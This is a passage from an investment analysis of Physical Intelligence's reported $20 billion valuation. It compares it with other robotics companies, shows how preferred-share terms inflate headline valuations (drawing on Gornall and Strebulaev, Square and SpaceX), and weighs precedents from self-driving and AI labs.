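Investors would do best to write down in advance what would change their minds. If most of the companies testing the API are paying for it a year from now, and their robots need less help, investors should raise their estimate of Physical Intelligence's chance of success. If most have switched to free models instead, investors should lower it by a similar amount. Investors who update only on good news can justify every new round.

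### What investors pay for other robotics companies

Buyers often check a price against what others have paid for similar companies. The table separates completed deals from talks, since a price under discussion can still change.

| Company | Valuation | Date | Status | What it sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skild AI | $14 billion | January 2026 | Closed | Robot models and deployments |
| Humanoid | $1.35 billion | July 2026 | Closed | Humanoids |
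| Agile Robots | $8.5 billion | November 2026 | Closed | Arms, hands, humanoids and models |
| Genesis AI | $3.5 billion | November 2026 | Closed | Robots and models |
| Figure AI | $38 billion, pre-money | October 2026 | Talks | Humanoids |
| Physical Intelligence | about $20 billion | October 2026 | Talks | Robot models |
| 1X | about $6 billion | 2026 | Talks, for a majority stake | Humanoids |

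Skild AI is the only one of these for which a revenue multiple is possible here, and its dates don't match. The January valuation, which appears in The Next Web's *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue*, falls between the two revenue figures:

$14 billion ÷ $30 million = 467 times the previous year's revenue

$14 billion ÷ $100 million = 140 times the run rate eight months later

The first multiple better reflects what investors knew when they agreed the price. The second divides an old price by newer sales, and a price agreed in September would probably have been higher. Multiples are little use at this stage, because valuing robot-model companies at 467 times revenue would have made Skild AI worth $47 billion in September and Physical Intelligence worth zero.

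At $20 billion, Physical Intelligence would be valued over 40% higher than Skild AI was in January, even though Physical Intelligence hasn't started selling. The investors discussing that price must think that its models are much better than Skild AI's, that Skild AI's kind of revenue isn't worth much, or that robotics as a whole has become more valuable since January.

The other companies are less similar to Physical Intelligence. Agile Robots, a 2018 spinoff from the German Aerospace Center (Dotson, 2026, *Agile Robots raises $500M funding led by SoftBank at $8.5B valuation*), has an established robot arm as well as humanoids. It plans to make about 2,000 humanoids in 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *SoftBank leads $500M round valuing Agile Robots at $8.5B*). Humanoid, valued at $1.35 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Humanoid raises $152M at $1.35B valuation to bring human-like robots into factories*),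 also builds its own machines. The Information reported talks about a majority stake in 1X, and buyers usually pay extra for control.

Figure's $38 billion valuation is weak support for Physical Intelligence's $20 billion. The News International's *Nvidia eyes major investment in Figure AI robotics* (2026) puts Figure's September 2025 round at $39 billion post-money. A pre-money valuation of $38 billion a year later would make its existing shares worth slightly less, or the same if rounding explains the gap. So the highest-valued company in the table hasn't gained value in a year when Physical Intelligence's valuation would have more than tripled.

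Nvidia, which has put money into Skild AI, Agile Robots and Figure, also has reasons to invest that an ordinary fund lacks. IT之家's *黄仁勋焦虑AI需求降温，曝英伟达拟再投10亿美元加码人形机器人企业Figure* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by The Information, says that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, wanted thousands of AI models to flourish so that the company would depend less on a few big customers. Three customers accounted for 44% of its sales in the six months to July. An investor with that aim can gain from a deal even if the shares do badly.

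Huang has since resigned. The Information's *Nscale, Firmus Deals Hinge on Nvidia Extending Investment Sprint* reports that some other deals now depend on whether Nvidia keeps investing. If Nvidia stops, prices across robotics could fall.

Suppose that only one of the seven companies in the table can reach $400 billion and the rest end up worthless. Their prices add up to about $91 billion, which implies a 23% chance that one of them gets there, or nearly 45% if investors want a return of 10% a year for seven years. The higher figure isn't absurd, but it leaves only about 55% for every other outcome, including a win for Google, Tesla or a Chinese company, or no winner at all.

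### How share terms raise the headline

Physical Intelligence's investors probably don't think the company is worth $20 billion, because that figure assumes every share is worth as much as the protected preferred shares they are likely to buy.

*Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020) estimated how much difference this makes. It used the legal filings of 135 American unicorns, private companies with headline valuations above $1 billion, to calculate a value for each class of share. The headline valuation was on average 48% above the company's fair value, and for 14 companies it was more than double. Nearly half of the 135 had a fair value below $1 billion.

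Gornall and Strebulaev's 2017 draft explains the method with an invented company. New investors pay $100 million for a tenth of it, so the headline valuation is $1 billion. Their $100 million also buys the right to get their money back if the company is acquired.

The model values the insurance by varying the company's future value at random and calculating what the new investors would receive in each case. It then finds the value of the whole company today at which their shares are worth exactly the $100 million they paid. That value is $771 million, so the headline valuation is 30% too high. Part of the gap comes from shares set aside for future employees, which the headline valuation includes although nobody owns them yet.

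More generous terms widen the gap. The right-hand column applies the same percentages to $20 billion.

| What the new investors get | Headline above fair value | Fair value behind a $20 billion headline |
|---|---|---|
| Their money back if the company is sold | 30% | $15.4 billion |
| The same, but ahead of earlier investors | 36% | $14.7 billion |
| 1.25 times their money back if it is sold | 42% | $14.1 billion |
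| Their money back in a stock-market listing too | 56% | $12.8 billion |
| A 25% profit in a listing | 75% | $11.4 billion |
| Twice their money back if it is sold | 94% | $10.3 billion |

These are only illustrations, because Physical Intelligence's terms are not public and its shares won't match the example. It would be selling a stake of about 5% instead of the example's 10%, which tends to widen the gap, but it has sold more preferred shares in the past, which tends to narrow it. The model assumes that the new investors pay a fair price for their own shares. If they are too optimistic, the company is worth even less.

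The payment company Square shows how large the gap can get. In October 2014 it sold shares at $15.46. Multiplying that price by 388 million shares gave a valuation of $6 billion, but Gornall and Strebulaev put the fair value at $2.2 billion. Square had guaranteed the buyers at least $18.56 per share if it went public. It went public 13 months later at $9, so the buyers received an extra $93 million worth of shares.

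Terms can even hide a fall in value. In August 2008, after several failed launches, SpaceX raised money at a valuation 36% higher than before by promising the new investors twice their money back. By the model's estimate, its fair value had fallen by 67%. SpaceX went on to do extremely well, so generous terms don't mean a company will fail. But the rise from $11.5 billion to $20 billion is weaker evidence of progress if the new shares come with better terms than the old ones.

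Protection also changes the bet. Take the earlier example of investors who pay $1 billion for a protected 5% stake before somebody buys the company for $5 billion. If the chance of that sale is 60%, they need only a 2% chance of the $400 billion outcome to break even:

2% × $20 billion + 60% × $1 billion = $1 billion

With ordinary shares, investors would get back only $550 million on average, because their 5% of a $5 billion sale would be $250 million. An investor can therefore agree to a $20 billion headline valuation without believing that the company has a 5% chance of great success. Employees have more reason to worry about the price, because they usually hold ordinary shares or options.

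### Earlier companies valued before revenue

Self-driving cars may be the closest precedent, since AI also controls machines there that can hurt people and sometimes need remote help. Argo AI, which developed driving software for Ford and Volkswagen, was valued at more than $7 billion in 2020. It closed in October 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was valued at more than $30 billion in January 2021. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

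Investors who backed Cruise in 2021 were right that driverless taxis would work, but Waymo was the company that succeeded. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, first took outside money in 2020, and raised more in February 2026 at a valuation of $126 billion, almost exactly what Physical Intelligence would need to reach in the base case. That took 17 years, and its parent funded it for the first 11. Physical Intelligence has no such parent and has to persuade investors again every year or so.

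AI labs give more reason for optimism. OpenAI had very little revenue when Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, but in October 2025 investors bought employees' shares at a $500 billion valuation. The 5% bet is on this kind of success, which came much faster than Waymo's. But OpenAI could sell ChatGPT to anyone with a web browser, whereas each new customer for a robot model needs a robot.

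Inflection AI, which made the chatbot Pi, raised money at a $4 billion valuation in June 2023. Nine months later Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license its technology. Larger deals of this type have followed. IT之家 reports that Nvidia agreed to spend $6 billion to license the software of Poolside, another AI lab, and hire its employees. *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (Constantin, 2026) describes early talks that could end the same way for Reflection AI.

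These are famous cases, not a random sample, so they can't show how often such bets pay off. They suggest that a lab with sought-after researchers can be worth billions to a larger company even if its own business never succeeds. A $6 billion deal for Physical Intelligence could repay the new investors' $1 billion in full if the money went to shareholders, but ordinary shares would be worth less than a third of the headline price.
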